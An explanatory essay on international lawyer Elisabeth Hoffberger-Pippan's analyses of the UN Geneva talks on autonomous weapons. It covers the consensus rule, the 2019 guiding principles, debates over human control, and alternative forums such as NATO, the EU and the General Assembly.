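# Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan on the UN talks on autonomous weapons

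## How the Geneva talks work, and who Hoffberger-Pippan is

Governments have met in Geneva since 2014, under a UN weapons treaty, to discuss whether international law needs new rules for autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a person ordering each attack. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan is an international lawyer who analysed those talks from 2021 to 2024. In 2021 she, Anja Dahlmann and Lydia Wachs argued that states agreed on the need for human control but not on what it requires. In 2022 she, Vanessa Vohs and Paula Köhler attributed the stalling of the talks partly to states deciding everything by consensus.

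Her fields are humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), human rights and arms control. She took her doctorate at the University of Linz with a thesis on less-lethal weapons, which Cambridge University Press published, according to TU Wien's short biography, *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*. The CV in *Dr Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), says that she taught and did research at Linz from 2015 to 2020, then worked until 2022 at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank. At SWP she worked on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research group that she headed from October 2021. The German Foreign Office paid for iPRAW, and Germany had its own position to defend in the talks. She worked in the human rights department of the Austrian foreign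 ministry in 2022 and joined PRIF in 2023. She appears to have left PRIF since. The European Forum Alpbach's *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan* still listed PRIF as her employer for its 2025 programme, but the International Institute for Peace in Vienna, in a notice of an April 2026 event, described her as an independent consultant and an affiliate of "the SFU" in that city, presumably Sigmund Freud University.

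### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapons system (AWS). Alexander Kmentt, who directs disarmament policy at the Austrian foreign ministry, offers a workable one in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He describes an AWS as a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The UN's official term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

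An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Ukrainian forces have responded by steering drones through fibre-optic cables, which reduces their range and flexibility. Manufacturers are therefore working on drones that can attack particular kinds of target, such as radar sites, with no link at all, according to *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026) in the Friedensgutachten, the yearly German peace report. If an operator launches such a drone towards a stretch of front and the link fails, its software can match a sensor reading to a stored profile of a radar, and the drone then dives at the target. This drone meets the definition of an AWS because the operator chose the area and the type of target, but nobody chose that radar at that moment. A drone is not an AWS if its software marks a camouflage net on a screen and then waits for the operator's decision.

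This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Ship-mounted guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles in automatic mode have met it for decades. Yet at a Geneva meeting in 2016, delegations generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, which can only be true under a much more demanding definition. The choice of definition matters because a government that reserves the term for a future machine with near-human understanding can support a ban without giving up anything it owns or plans to buy.

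### A treaty built for additions

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from the early 1980s. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties can agree to add a sixth, even on a weapon that has not yet reached the battlefield. For example, they banned blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them.

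In the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, gives an insider's account of how autonomous weapons came to the CCW. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the subject in a report to the Human Rights Council. Kane thought it belonged with the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Sixteen countries spoke there in favour of action under the CCW. One attraction was that a new protocol could be added to it. Another, which Kane thinks clearly mattered to governments, was that the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block what it dislikes. Kmentt goes further, saying that some of the states that promoted the CCW as the venue knew they could use its working methods to block progress. The incentive they describe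 is clear enough, but neither offers documents to prove the motive, and both wanted the talks to move faster.

The parties began with informal meetings of experts, one each spring from 2014 to 2016. The first lasted four days, and few of the governments present had a national policy on the subject. Attendance had reached 94 states by 2016. That December the CCW's Review Conference, the main meeting that the parties hold about every five years, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to take over and meet for two weeks a year instead of one. Any CCW party may take part, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* also lists states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations as participants. In 2017 the group met for only one of its two weeks, in November, because several parties had not paid their contributions and there was no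 money for interpreters and conference services.

### How one objection stops a decision

Under the consensus rule, the CCW parties adopt a decision only if no state formally objects. The chair presents a text, asks whether any delegation objects, and brings down the gavel if none does. If one does, the chair suspends the discussion, looks for wording the objector can accept, and tries again. Any party to the convention may object, and a small state's objection has the same formal effect as a great power's. Observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross may speak but cannot block decisions.

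A state that wants no treaty has several chances to prevent one:

- **The agenda.** Until the delegations accept an agenda, the session cannot formally begin its work, and an argument over procedure can use up days set aside for substance.
- **The report.** The group records its conclusions in a report, which it adopts at the end. One objection can remove a sentence, or the whole report if the objector holds out. The chair may still publish a summary, but only on the chair's own authority.
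- **The mandate.** The GGE can merely recommend what it should do next. The decision lies with the CCW parties at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, again by consensus. Without a new mandate the group has no authority to meet.
- **The protocol.** Even a finished text would need the consent of every party present before the CCW could adopt it.

The order of these stages matters because an opponent can prevent a treaty at an early one, by blocking the mandate to write it, without explaining which rule it finds unacceptable. The possibility of an objection also shapes drafts before anyone formally objects, since a chair who wants a report by the end of the week will leave out what one delegation has said it will not accept.

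Consensus requires less support than unanimity, though a determined opponent can block a text under either. A unanimous vote would require each delegation to declare itself in favour. Under consensus nobody votes, and a government that dislikes a text can keep silent, let it pass and put its reservations on record afterwards. Governments also don't have to attend. In April 2018 delegations from 82 countries attended the GGE, while the convention had roughly 125 parties, and the absent ones could not block anything.

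Under majority voting, a single state cannot block a treaty. In July 2017, at a UN conference in New York that followed the General Assembly's voting rules, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. In the CCW, the Dutch objection would have been enough to stop the treaty. But the nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the conference, and the treaty does not bind them. Defenders of the CCW emphasize this trade-off, arguing that rules on AWS will work only if all the militarily significant states help to write them. Kmentt replies that waiting for everyone guarantees a standstill, and that a state committed to humanitarian law should be willing to renounce unlawful weapons whatever its rivals do.

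### A mandate to discuss and a mandate to negotiate

The parties give the GGE a mandate that sets out what it may do and for how long. If the mandate were to negotiate, delegations would draft a protocol for the parties to adopt. Under a mandate to discuss, they exchange views and write a report. They may discuss a treaty and what should be in it, but nobody has the task of producing one.

Up to 2019 every mandate was for discussion, although the wording changed. In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. For the 2016 meeting they added that participants could agree by consensus on recommendations for further work. Kane called this quite an important step, because it allowed the meeting to propose the GGE. The GGE's task was then to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Laura Bruun quotes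 this wording from the mandate in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, her chapter in the 2021 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

By 2018 many delegations wanted more than this. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted 26 states in favour of a ban that April. African countries supported a ban as a group. China said it wanted a protocol that would prohibit only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Five states explicitly refused to move to treaty negotiations, and under the consensus rule one refusal was enough to block them. In her Carnegie Council article that May, Kane concluded that a negotiating mandate was very unlikely. She also expected the opponents to resist moving the subject to the General Assembly, where they could lose a vote.

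She was right about the mandate. In 2019 the GGE recommended that it next work on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of a "normative and operational framework". In the group's report, as Bruun quotes it, the words "and development" are in square brackets, which the UN usually uses for wording that not everyone has accepted. That November the parties gave the group two more years and included development in its mandate. Such a framework could be a treaty, a political declaration or a manual of good practice, so states with opposite aims could all agree to work on it.

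### The 2019 guiding principles

The main product of these years is a list of 11 guiding principles. The GGE agreed on ten of them in August 2018 and added one in 2019, and the CCW parties endorsed the full list that November.

Under the principles, humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including any autonomous ones that states may develop and use. The principles also require people to retain responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and call for states to consider this responsibility across the weapon's whole life cycle. A related principle requires accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, which includes operating them within a responsible chain of human command.

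Under another principle, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This follows Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which Hoffberger-Pippan discusses in a part she wrote alone for Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025). She notes that, on the prevailing view, Article 36 does not reflect customary law, so it binds only the parties to the protocol. The guiding principle does not extend this duty to other states, because it refers to obligations that states already have. The United States, for example, has never ratified the protocol, although it reviews its weapons under national policy. Hoffberger-Pippan adds that the exact scope of a review is far from clear when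 a weapon contains AI.

Under the remaining principles from 2018, states should guard such weapons against hacking, theft and proliferation, and build risk assessment into design and testing. They should consider whether the technology could help armed forces comply with the law. They should not anthropomorphise it when they make policy, or hamper the peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The final principle is that the CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject, which was of some use to governments that wanted to keep it out of the General Assembly.

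Under the principle added in 2019, what diplomats call human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of an AWS complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, and how much is necessary depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

The principles are not binding in themselves. The parties adopted them as a political text that does not prejudge later discussions, and no state has to ratify them or answer for breaking them. States are still bound by any existing law that the principles restate. Governments have also disagreed about what the principles are for. In 2020, according to Bruun, Finland and France considered them ready for states to put into practice at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, thought they needed further work.

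The principles do not define an AWS, and they leave open whether new law is needed. The 2019 session ended with the same four options as the year before: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, or no new legal measures.

Human control is the largest gap in the principles. They require human responsibility and a suitable degree of human–machine interaction, but they do not require a person to control each attack. Delegations could not agree on a name for the idea. Many spoke of "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". In the case of the drone sent against radar sites, every CCW party accepts that humanitarian law governs the attack and that people remain responsible for it. But the principles do not settle whether the commander must be able to call the drone back, how long and over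 how wide an area it may search, or whether someone has to see the radar before the drone destroys it.

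## 2021: agreement on human control, but not on what it requires

In April 2021, while the pandemic kept the GGE from meeting, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) tried to explain why governments had not closed this gap. SWP published their eight-page paper, *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, in German, with recommendations for Germany. They saw a fairly broad consensus that people must keep a decisive role in military decisions to kill. But governments had not worked out what this principle demands in practice, and the paper gives this as one reason the talks had stalled.

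The paper favours a rule on human control over a ban on a type of weapon. A treaty can ban cluster munitions by describing them, but autonomous functions can appear on very different platforms or be spread across several connected ones. A definition tied to artificial intelligence would also become outdated as the technology changed. The authors think the legal and ethical assessment of a weapon depends mainly on how much influence people have when they use it, so a treaty should regulate that influence. It would govern how armed forces make decisions instead of limiting the number or range of a weapon. The authors consider this new approach difficult but not impossible.

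Their survey of national positions suggests that the consensus was thin. Germany, Brazil and six other states had jointly called for human control over the selection and engagement of targets. Germany wanted the operator to know enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and how the two interact, but did not insist on constant physical control. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted a legal duty of human control together with a ban. Russia accepted human control in principle, but wanted each state to decide what it meant and saw no use in universal standards. China accepted it too, although the authors doubted that China would hold to it, given its military ambitions in AI. The United States rejected the phrase "human control". The authors found little common ground beyond the view that people should be able to foresee what a weapon will do, answer for it and intervene in some way.

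Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) also found common positions among a majority of CCW parties that July, in *Areas of Alignment* (2021). Both organisations want a treaty.

The lack of a standard also caused problems outside the Geneva talks. Germany, France and Spain were developing a joint air combat system without having agreed on what its autonomous functions would be allowed to do. The European Defence Fund planned to refuse money for weapons that undermine human control, but had no criteria for identifying them. Many governments were putting off national rules until there were international ones.

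### iPRAW's model

Dahlmann and her co-authors all worked for iPRAW and took their account of human control from the panel. Most of that account predates Hoffberger-Pippan's arrival. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes an event during the GGE's April 2018 meeting where the panel presented a report on the human role. iPRAW returned to the subject in *Focus on Human Control* (2019).

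In this model, human control requires that at least one person understands the situation and at least one has a way to intervene. Designers have to make both possible when they build the weapon, which iPRAW calls "control by design". The people operating the weapon must then be able to do both while it is running, with enough time to intervene, which is "control in use".

In a 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW said that understanding the situation requires operators to monitor both the surroundings and the weapon. They need to monitor the surroundings because civilians may walk in, or a combatant may surrender or be wounded, and attacking that person would then be unlawful. Monitoring the weapon lets them notice a malfunction or a hack before it does serious damage. They don't have to understand the software, but the interface must let them see why the system produced a given result. If something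 fails, the weapon should stop using force at once and show clearly what the operator needs to do. Several people may share these tasks.

The jammed drone sent against radar sites is a hard case for this model. Before launch, the commander can study the area and restrict the search to a few square kilometres and twenty minutes. Once the link is lost, nobody can learn that an ambulance has stopped beside the radar or call the drone back. iPRAW called such limits "boxed autonomy". The panel told the GGE that they can reduce the harm a weapon does inside the box but do not make the weapon itself more predictable. If control in use means that somebody can intervene throughout the attack, this drone does not meet the requirement, however carefully the commander sets the limits.

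Outside the panel, Peter Asaro, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, welcomed the distinction between control by design and control in use. He added that ultimate responsibility for force lies in the specific context of its use, so good design could not replace judgment in that context. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, derived a similar pair of requirements from humanitarian law: enough information about the attack, and enough ability to adjust the weapon's behaviour as circumstances change.

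### Why the answer varies with context

Dahlmann and her co-authors thought no single definition of human control could cover every use of an AWS. In their account, the control required depends on three factors that affect one another: the parameters of the attack, such as its target and duration; the surroundings of the target; and the interaction between people and machine. If a weapon operates for days over a large area and might harm civilians, commanders need to supervise it closely to react to surprises and revise their legal assessment. They need less supervision for a short attack on a military object far from any civilian.

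The paper contrasts a system that shoots down missiles on the open sea with one that stops combatants from crossing a border on land. The first probably needs looser supervision, because an incoming missile is easy to tell apart from other objects and few civilians are likely to be nearby. A person approaching a border may be a soldier, a smuggler or a refugee, and a soldier may be trying to surrender.

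iPRAW's 2019 statement has a sharper pair, because the machinery is nearly the same in both cases. One system intercepts incoming munitions. The other does this too, but also fires back at the place they came from. For interception, the panel thought that good design and continued supervision could be enough. Before any counterattack, somebody has to understand what is at the source of the fire and make a legal judgment about it, since the launcher may be standing in a schoolyard. A definition based on technical autonomy would treat the two systems alike.

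The SWP authors applied the same reasoning to MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases against rockets and shells. It meets their definition of an AWS, but they judged that in many contexts it is under sufficient human control, even in the mode that runs without human intervention. Armed forces would welcome that conclusion, but it is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, which describes an AWS as a weapon without human control over target selection and attack. "Control" seems to mean a person's involvement in each engagement in that passage, but adequate influence overall in the discussion of MANTIS. Only the second meaning allows the authors to ban LAWS, which they understand as weapons without *sufficient* human control, and still keep MANTIS. The scope of their ban therefore depends on what counts as sufficient.

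### Does the law already require human control?

Hoffberger-Pippan wrote for lawyers about human control in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Control*, an article in the Max Planck Yearbook of United Nations Law. The SWP paper also argues briefly that, although no treaty imposes a duty of human control, one follows at least indirectly from humanitarian law. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and break off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. In fast-changing situations, these judgments require an understanding of context that, according to the paper, machines lack, though machines can help people by gathering and preparing data.

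Some experts see no gap in responsibility, because a commander always answers for the attacks he or she orders, whatever the weapon. The three reply that holding a commander responsible makes sense only if the commander could foresee what the weapon would do.

The United States disputed the main legal step, saying in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, that humanitarian law "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". In its view, the law is meant to ensure that the use of a weapon respects distinction, proportionality and precautions. If a weapon achieves that with little supervision, the law requires nothing more. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) takes a position closer to the SWP paper's. It holds that these rules presuppose human judgment in the specific context, and that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must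 determine whether it is lawful.

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as one attack, a question that iPRAW examined in its 2019 report on human control. A commander might send ten drones to search an area for six hours. If the whole mission is one attack, a careful judgment at launch may be enough, but if each dive on a target is a separate attack, someone has to judge each one as it comes. A government can accept the Red Cross's sentence about human judgment and still treat the whole mission as one attack. The indirect argument is therefore good evidence that a person must make the legal decision, but much weaker evidence that a person must be able to intervene after launch. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) still found it unclear or disputed in some respects how humanitarian law applies to AWS.

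The paper also discusses the ethical view that whoever leads an attack should have to carry it on their conscience, and that a weapon violates its target's dignity if it reduces a person to a data point. A utilitarian, who looks only at results, could accept that violation if it saved many lives. The paper does not settle the matter in general, but it concludes that autonomous weapons would probably be ruled out for the German armed forces if one takes the duty-based view common in German court rulings and also believes that too much automation of targeting violates dignity.

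Ethical objections can enter legal argument through the Martens Clause. According to the Lieber Institute's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, a Russian delegate drafted it in 1899 to get past a diplomatic deadlock. In cases not covered by treaty rules, it keeps people protected by principles drawn from custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. The SWP paper does not use the clause.

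### The guiding principles and iPRAW's recommendations

The SWP paper covers the 2019 guiding principles in a few sentences. It calls them one component of the framework that the GGE was supposed to develop, and says that the parties affirmed in them the essential role of human–machine interaction. It treats that phrase as an umbrella term for the competing ideas of control and judgment, but does not examine the wording of the principle itself.

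The principle on human-machine interaction allows such interaction at various stages of a weapon's life, so a government might argue that careful design is enough. Article 36 (2019), a non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, pointed out that the principle also refers to the operational context. It argued that at least some of the interaction should therefore take place when people can consider that context. The organisation was scathing about the principle that humanitarian law applies to AWS, because no state had ever denied this.

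The three SWP authors wanted Germany to press for more detailed principles. Germany could instead promote a binding treaty outside the CCW, but in their view that would waste a chance to restrain an arms race among the major powers at least a little. It could also accept the deadlock, but the EU and NATO needed a common concept in any case. Non-binding documents and fuller guiding principles seemed more likely to keep the United States, Russia and China involved, and perhaps to draw concessions from them.

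That year the panel also put recommendations to the GGE in iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021). PRIF's website lists the report under Hoffberger-Pippan's name but gives iPRAW as its author, so its views belong to the panel. Its three building blocks are the challenges that regulation must address, the human element at the core of any regulation, and the elements of the framework. Dahlmann (2024), in *The Debate on a Regulation of LAWS*, cited the report for a two-layer design, with general rules in binding law and specifications in non-binding documents. The framework could include the guiding principles, requirements for design, development and use, some form of transparency or verification, regular reviews and an advisory board. The SWP paper divides the rules in the same way, putting a broadly worded duty of human control in a CCW instrument and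 the details in collections of good practice.

The GGE resumed meeting in person in 2021. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the group could not agree on a report for that December's Review Conference, and the chair issued a summary instead.

### Would a precise standard have brought agreement?

Some later evidence supports the SWP diagnosis. *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that three ways of exercising control had become widely accepted by 2022: limits on the weapon, limits on where it operates, and human–machine interaction during use. These are close to the paper's three factors. Delegations could evidently become more specific about the means of control and still agree. But a list of means does not establish how much of each a commander needs, and that amount would determine which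 weapons are allowed.

"Meaningful human control" attracted governments partly because of its "constructive ambiguity", according to *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), which saw the ambiguity as a way to bridge their positions. Attempts to define the phrase have led to opposite results. The SWP paper reports that Article 36, which coined the phrase, does not consider control meaningful if a person merely approves an attack after receiving information filtered by a machine. Yet *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that even an unsupervised weapon can be under meaningful human control, provided it extends the will of the person who deploys it. The jammed drone would surely fail the first test but might pass the second, so any text precise enough to decide its case would have forced governments to choose between the two definitions.

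The three authors also called it a central problem that the United States, other NATO members, Russia and probably China would not accept binding rules. Two months earlier, in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Frank Sauer, another member of iPRAW, had written that regulation was difficult because it needed new diplomatic language and because states found the military value of autonomy hard to give up. The first reason is close to the SWP diagnosis. The second suggests that better language would not have been enough, because a state that wants to keep a weapon has more reason to object once a rule clearly forbids it. Russia's refusal of universal standards fits this explanation better than it fits confusion about what human control means.

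A precise standard would probably have helped governments that already wanted limits, such as those sharing a combat aircraft or a defence fund. It would more likely have exposed the disagreement among the CCW parties as a whole. The paper's own proposal partly reflects this, since it keeps the binding rule general and puts the details in non-binding documents.

The GGE on LAWS took the same approach in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (2025). It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two rival terms and leaves the amount to context. The argument over legal force also continued. The campaigners at Stop Killer Robots wanted one set of the draft's requirements to be binding, so in *Box IV* (March 2026) they asked delegates to delete a phrase introducing that set as something "in addition to their legal obligations".

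## 2022: why the talks had stalled, and where else to hold them

In 2021 Hoffberger-Pippan and two colleagues advised Germany to keep working inside the CCW. But Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an SWP Comment dated 5 July, that the Geneva talks had in effect already failed and that Germany should prepare for other forums.

Their main argument starts from the consensus rule, under which the GGE cannot regulate AWS unless Russia agrees. Russia called meaningful human control indispensable but opposed any extension of existing international law. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the authors saw no prospect of constructive cooperation with Russia for the foreseeable future. Governments that wanted rules therefore had to look outside the GGE.

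The consensus rule and Russia's opposition to new law are enough to rule out a treaty, and both predate the invasion. The invasion adds the expectation that nobody could persuade Russia to change its position or even to accept something weaker. Yet in 2021 Russia had supported a non-binding manual or compendium, according to Bruun in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The argument that even this was now out of reach depends on the claim that cooperation had ended, which was slightly overstated. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) shows that Russia let the group adopt a thin set of conclusions on 29 July, three weeks after the Comment appeared.

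### What Russia did in March 2022

Russia attended the GGE's March session, although the authors write in their summary that it boycotted it. The United Nations lists Russia among the 73 CCW parties that took part that year, and the authors themselves later describe Russian diplomats using the session to justify the invasion, and many delegates walking out during Russia's closing remarks. *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson 2022) covers the session for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a treaty.

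When the session opened on 7 March, the Russian delegation refused to adopt the agenda. It argued that it was facing discrimination because sanctions made it harder for its experts to travel from Moscow. Germany replied that the journey was inconvenient but possible, and that Russia had chosen not to send anyone from its capital. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The British delegation pointed out that it had not held up the Review Conference three months earlier, when pandemic rules kept it from attending.

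This dispute took up two of the session's five days, or a fifth of the GGE's official meeting time for 2022. Russia then let the others discuss substance from Wednesday to Friday, but only informally and with the webcast off. The GGE did not adopt its agenda until 25 July.

"Boycott" is therefore the wrong word, unless it refers to the experts who stayed in Moscow. The difference matters because the other delegations could have adopted the agenda on the first morning if Russia had stayed away.

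They would still have disagreed about what to do next. During the informal days they discussed three proposals, none from Russia. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a list of principles and good practices. The United Kingdom also proposed a document on how humanitarian law applies to AWS. Ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol. Acheson, who had to rely on second-hand reports for those three days, wrote that a majority supported a binding treaty and a handful of delegations opposed one.

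### The Review Conference of December 2021

The Review Conference is a better test of how much of the deadlock was due to Russia, because it took place two months before the invasion. The GGE had prepared for it with 20 days of meetings, more than in any earlier year. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a political declaration to record the progress so far, followed by a mandate to work towards an "instrument" on AWS.

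Bruun reports objections to both parts. India, Turkey and the United States considered the draft declaration too far-reaching, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted it to go well beyond the 2019 guiding principles. The United States also worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia opposed the chair's mandate and wanted to renew the 2019 one unchanged. In the end the group agreed on only a few paragraphs and recommended no mandate.

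The Review Conference, which met from 13 to 17 December, told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The conference gave the GGE ten days for this in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Sixteen states, including Germany, protested that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

Accounts of who was to blame differ, partly because they explain different failures. SIPRI attributes much of the GGE's failure to adopt a substantive report to Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba. Bruun lists Cuba among the states that wanted a treaty, so resistance to the draft did not come only from governments that wanted no new rules. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) addresses the failure to open treaty negotiations, and names Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opponents of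 a binding protocol. Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* singles out Russia and the United States, both of which had ambitious plans for autonomous weapons.

Bruun lists ten states that warned, in varying degrees, against premature regulation: Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the nine besides Russia could have blocked a mandate to negotiate, so Russia's conduct cannot be the main reason that treaty negotiations never began. It does account for the lost days in March 2022 and for much of the weakness of the 2021 report.

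### Disputes older than the invasion

Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues partly accept this. They write that substantive disagreements had ruled out a quick agreement even before the invasion. The first they discuss is the lack of a common definition. Most states supported the Red Cross's definition, which is as broad as Kmentt's. China would count only systems that can modify or expand their own strategic mission. Other governments saw no need for a definition and preferred to discuss how people and machines should interact.

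In 2021 France proposed a compromise, with German support, that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Under the proposal, a fully autonomous weapon selects its target, starts the attack and can also change its mission. A partially autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets within a framework that its operators have set.

Under these definitions, the Red Cross would call the jammed drone that searches for radar sites an AWS. France and Germany would call it partially autonomous and permit it under conditions, while China would not count it as an AWS. The weapons that France and Germany would ban are very close to the only ones that China recognises as AWS, so all three governments could support that ban and keep the drone.

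The Comment recommends that Germany base its national position on the French distinction. Bruun found that several delegations doubted whether a treaty could sort weapons by their level of autonomy, and that agreement seemed to be forming around rules on how armed forces use them. The SWP paper that Hoffberger-Pippan co-wrote in 2021 had also taken that approach. The Comment combines the two by recommending that Germany specify the human control that partially autonomous weapons require. Nearly all the difficult cases, including the drone, would fall into that category.

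Its authors were more critical of the word "lethal", which France and Germany had kept. They argued that non-lethal weapons can also cause great suffering and are hard to distinguish from lethal ones. Most of the GGE agreed, but India, Israel and Russia insisted on the word.

The dispute over "human control" and "human judgment" was partly about language. According to the Comment, the United States understood "control" to mean direct manual intervention in the weapon, and preferred to speak of controlling a weapon's effects. Supporters of "human control" wanted control over the weapon as well. In 2021, the United States, Canada and Israel kept the phrase out of the GGE's agreed language. The Comment suggested that Germany adopt "human control and judgement", which the ICRC (2021) had used in its position on AWS. This phrase does not settle the case of the jammed drone, and the Comment added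 that it would help only if states could agree on the human role itself.

The third dispute was the arms race between the United States, Russia and China. China said it supported regulation, but it also intended to become "the world AI leader" by 2030. The authors suspected that it had chosen a narrow definition to avoid being bound.

### Frank Sauer's explanation

Sauer did not think the missing definition had held up the talks. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he argued that the search for one had been a mistake from the beginning, and that some governments justified delay by complaining that there wasn't one. An inspector cannot tell from the outside how far a weapon depends on a person, so states had to agree on which decisions people should make, and diplomats had no established language for discussing that.

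Sauer gave equal weight to the military value of autonomy. A weapon that needs no radio link is harder to detect or disrupt, and it reacts without waiting for a remote operator. One person can direct dozens or hundreds of them. Armed forces could at least partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons, and blinding lasers had always been an exotic capability that was easy to give up. Sauer thought governments saw no such substitute for autonomy. His examples included Israel, Australia and India, which hoped to catch up with more advanced militaries. He also described an "arms control winter", in which older agreements such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces had already collapsed.

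This explains the ten reluctant states of December 2021 better than the quarrel with Russia does. Sauer had thought that the parties could agree on wording about human control in time for the Review Conference, but they did not, which suggests that military interests were the bigger obstacle. If so, better relations with Russia would not have been enough to produce a treaty, and a new forum would mainly have helped governments that were already prepared to accept limits.

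### NATO, the EU and the United Nations

Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues did not expect NATO to regulate AWS, which is outside its remit. They saw it as a place where allies could settle their differences before speaking elsewhere. NATO's 2021 AI strategy contained six principles for responsible use but barely covered the human role. A more detailed plan on autonomy was due in autumn 2022, and they could not tell whether it would mainly reflect the American view. NATO also had a working party of researchers on "meaningful human control", a term the United States rejected. Austria and Ireland, which were active in Geneva but outside the alliance, could join the discussion through NATO's Partnership for Peace.

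The authors were more ambitious for the EU. If its members agreed on a common position, they might set a standard that other countries would follow, which is known as the Brussels effect. The authors cited cybersecurity as a precedent. But the effect depends largely on companies wanting to sell in the European market, and the Russian and Chinese armed forces don't have that incentive. The EU had more direct influence over its own weapons projects. Twenty-five member states were cooperating on defence under a scheme called PESCO. In one Estonian-led project, Germany and nine other members were developing an unmanned ground vehicle, and Portugal was leading work on an AI-based anti-submarine system. The authors wanted officials to examine how people would control these machines and to take the results to NATO and the UN.

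At the UN, they considered the General Assembly and its First Committee. They wrongly claimed that dissenting states could block any decision in the First Committee because it normally adopts resolutions unanimously. Under rule 125 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, its committees decide by a majority of the members present and voting. The First Committee does adopt many texts without a vote, but a state that objects can only force a vote, which it may lose. In 2016 the committee voted by 123 to 38 to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with the United States and Russia both voting against.

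The authors correctly note that the General Assembly decides by majority and that its resolutions do not bind states. They value a resolution mainly for its political weight, but the 2016 resolution also convened the conference that wrote the nuclear ban treaty. Their advice that Germany prepare for a First Committee debate still holds, but opponents of a treaty had fewer ways to block it at the UN than the authors suggested.

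### A position for Germany

The authors argued that Germany could not play much of a part in any of these forums until it knew what it wanted. The coalition government had promised to help outlaw lethal autonomous weapons "completely beyond the control of humans". Beyond that, Germany had no national position, unlike France and the United States. The authors suggested this was because the foreign and defence ministries disagreed and because Germany preferred to reach agreement with important partners before acting.

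They wanted the position to draw on iPRAW's model of control and to set out red lines for different situations, such as stricter rules for weapons used in a city than for an autonomous submarine.

The position should also recognise the military benefits of autonomy, such as speed, precision and protection for soldiers. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had just announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces and promised to spend more than two percent of GDP on defence. The authors expected some of the new money to speed up projects with autonomous functions, including the joint combat aircraft with France and Spain. Germany, too, was reluctant to give up a useful technology, as Sauer's explanation would predict, and the authors did not ask it to give that technology up.

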